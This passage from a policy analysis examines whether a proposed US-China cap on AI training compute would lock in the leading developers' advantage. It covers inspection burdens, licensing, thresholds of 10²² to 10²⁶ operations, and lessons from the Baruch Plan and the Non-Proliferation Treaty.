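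A cap would also make the leaders' money less useful. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, a gap that no law imposed. Under the draft agreement, anyone with 1,000 H100s could do the largest legal run in under 12 days. A richer company could try many more runs of that size, but a large search for the best training settings would itself count as training under the draft, and inspectors would have to approve each run above 10²² operations.

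Businesses are already adopting models from developers behind the leaders. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. Most office work does not need the smartest model, so a leader that could no longer improve its product would have trouble charging more for it. OpenRouter's rankings probably exaggerate how far ordinary companies have switched, though, because its customers are developers who shop around.

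The leading developers would lose some of their secrecy too. Inspectors would see the code and data of every run above 10²² operations, and developers would have to hand over copies of the resulting models on request. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's risks. Developers that withhold research records even from the British Parliament, as Anthropic does, would probably resist these requirements.

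Scher and colleagues also accept that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index of ability, seven months amounts to about 8 points. If training stopped everywhere, American companies would keep that lead but lose the chance to extend it. Whether this counts as protection depends on what the lead is for. An 8-point advantage that lasted ten years would be worth a good deal to a company selling AI services, but much less to a government that hoped its companies would reach superintelligence first.

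A cap on the size of training runs would make it harder for rivals to match a leader's records of past large runs. But the leader would also have less use for those records, because developers need them mostly to plan larger runs, which the cap would forbid. The records would matter again if governments lifted the cap, though by then the methods might have changed and the engineers might have left.

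### Who says that the rules favour incumbents?

The dispute over whether AI rules would hurt competition began well before anyone drafted a cap on training. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI developers above a certain capability level. That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused large technology companies of stoking fears of human extinction to bring in rules that would hurt their open-source competitors.

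*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for regulation often help to write it, and that the result can "convert public fears into private moats". The risk is greatest when the technology changes quickly, the industry knows much more than its regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. All three conditions hold for AI. The argument does not show that a particular rule is bad, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

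Supporters reply that a high threshold spares small companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that training runs below the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations avoid the extra scrutiny. Only a few companies can do larger runs, and they do so once or twice a year, so the leaders carry most of the burden.

That answer works well for rules that impose duties, but not for a cap of 10²⁴ operations, which is a hundredth of the usual threshold. Developers had already trained at least 50 models above that level by mid-2025, so a cap there would stop many companies from doing what their competitors had already done. A duty to report large training runs burdens the leading developer every time it does one, whereas a ban on them least restricts the company that has just finished one.

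*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly defends thresholds for procedural rules, such as a duty to register a large system with the government, because such rules often have little downside. Rules that forbid certain uses of a model would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits, and regulators would have to be able to revise them. The case for registration therefore does not by itself justify a ban on training.

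Another reply is that regulators have no better measure than computation before a model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that regulators can estimate computation in advance and that outsiders may be able to verify it. But it recommends using computation only as a first filter, because efficiency improves quickly and developers are shifting computation from training to inference. The shift to inference matters for competition because a rule based only on training applies to less and less of what the leading developers do.

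Licensing strengthens the objection that limits on training protect the developers already ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a regime in which only developers who accept oversight may train potentially risky models. A company with lawyers, safety staff and a record of dealing with regulators would qualify more easily than a new company. Regulators could reduce this advantage by publishing clear conditions and applying them to the leaders' existing models too.

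### The warning from the Baruch Plan

Governments raise the same objection against one another. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and carried out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

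In a review of nuclear analogies, Hatz reports that, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also discusses, give further reasons for the plan's failure, including the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The case shows that an unequal offer can give a rival a strong reason to refuse, but a fairer plan might have failed too.

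Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. The treaty is openly unequal, letting five states keep their nuclear weapons while committing the other members never to acquire them. They think it became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping the weapons out of other hands. They doubt that governments can reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like.

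Scher and colleagues' draft agreement avoids the Baruch Plan's main fault by giving China a share of control. China would sit with the United States on the council that runs the agreement and could veto the council's decisions, and Chinese inspectors could block American training runs. China would still start with slightly weaker models, but this handicap is smaller than the one its weapon designers accepted when they stopped testing.

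Other countries would have much less say. The council would begin with two members. It could invite more, and it could amend the agreement without the other countries' consent. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips. Hatz notes that such arrangements, like the nuclear regime before them, are often criticized as clubs of advanced states that deepen the division between those who have a technology and those who do not. A French or Indian company that wanted to train a new model with 10²³ operations would need permission from inspectors of the two countries whose companies had already trained far larger ones.
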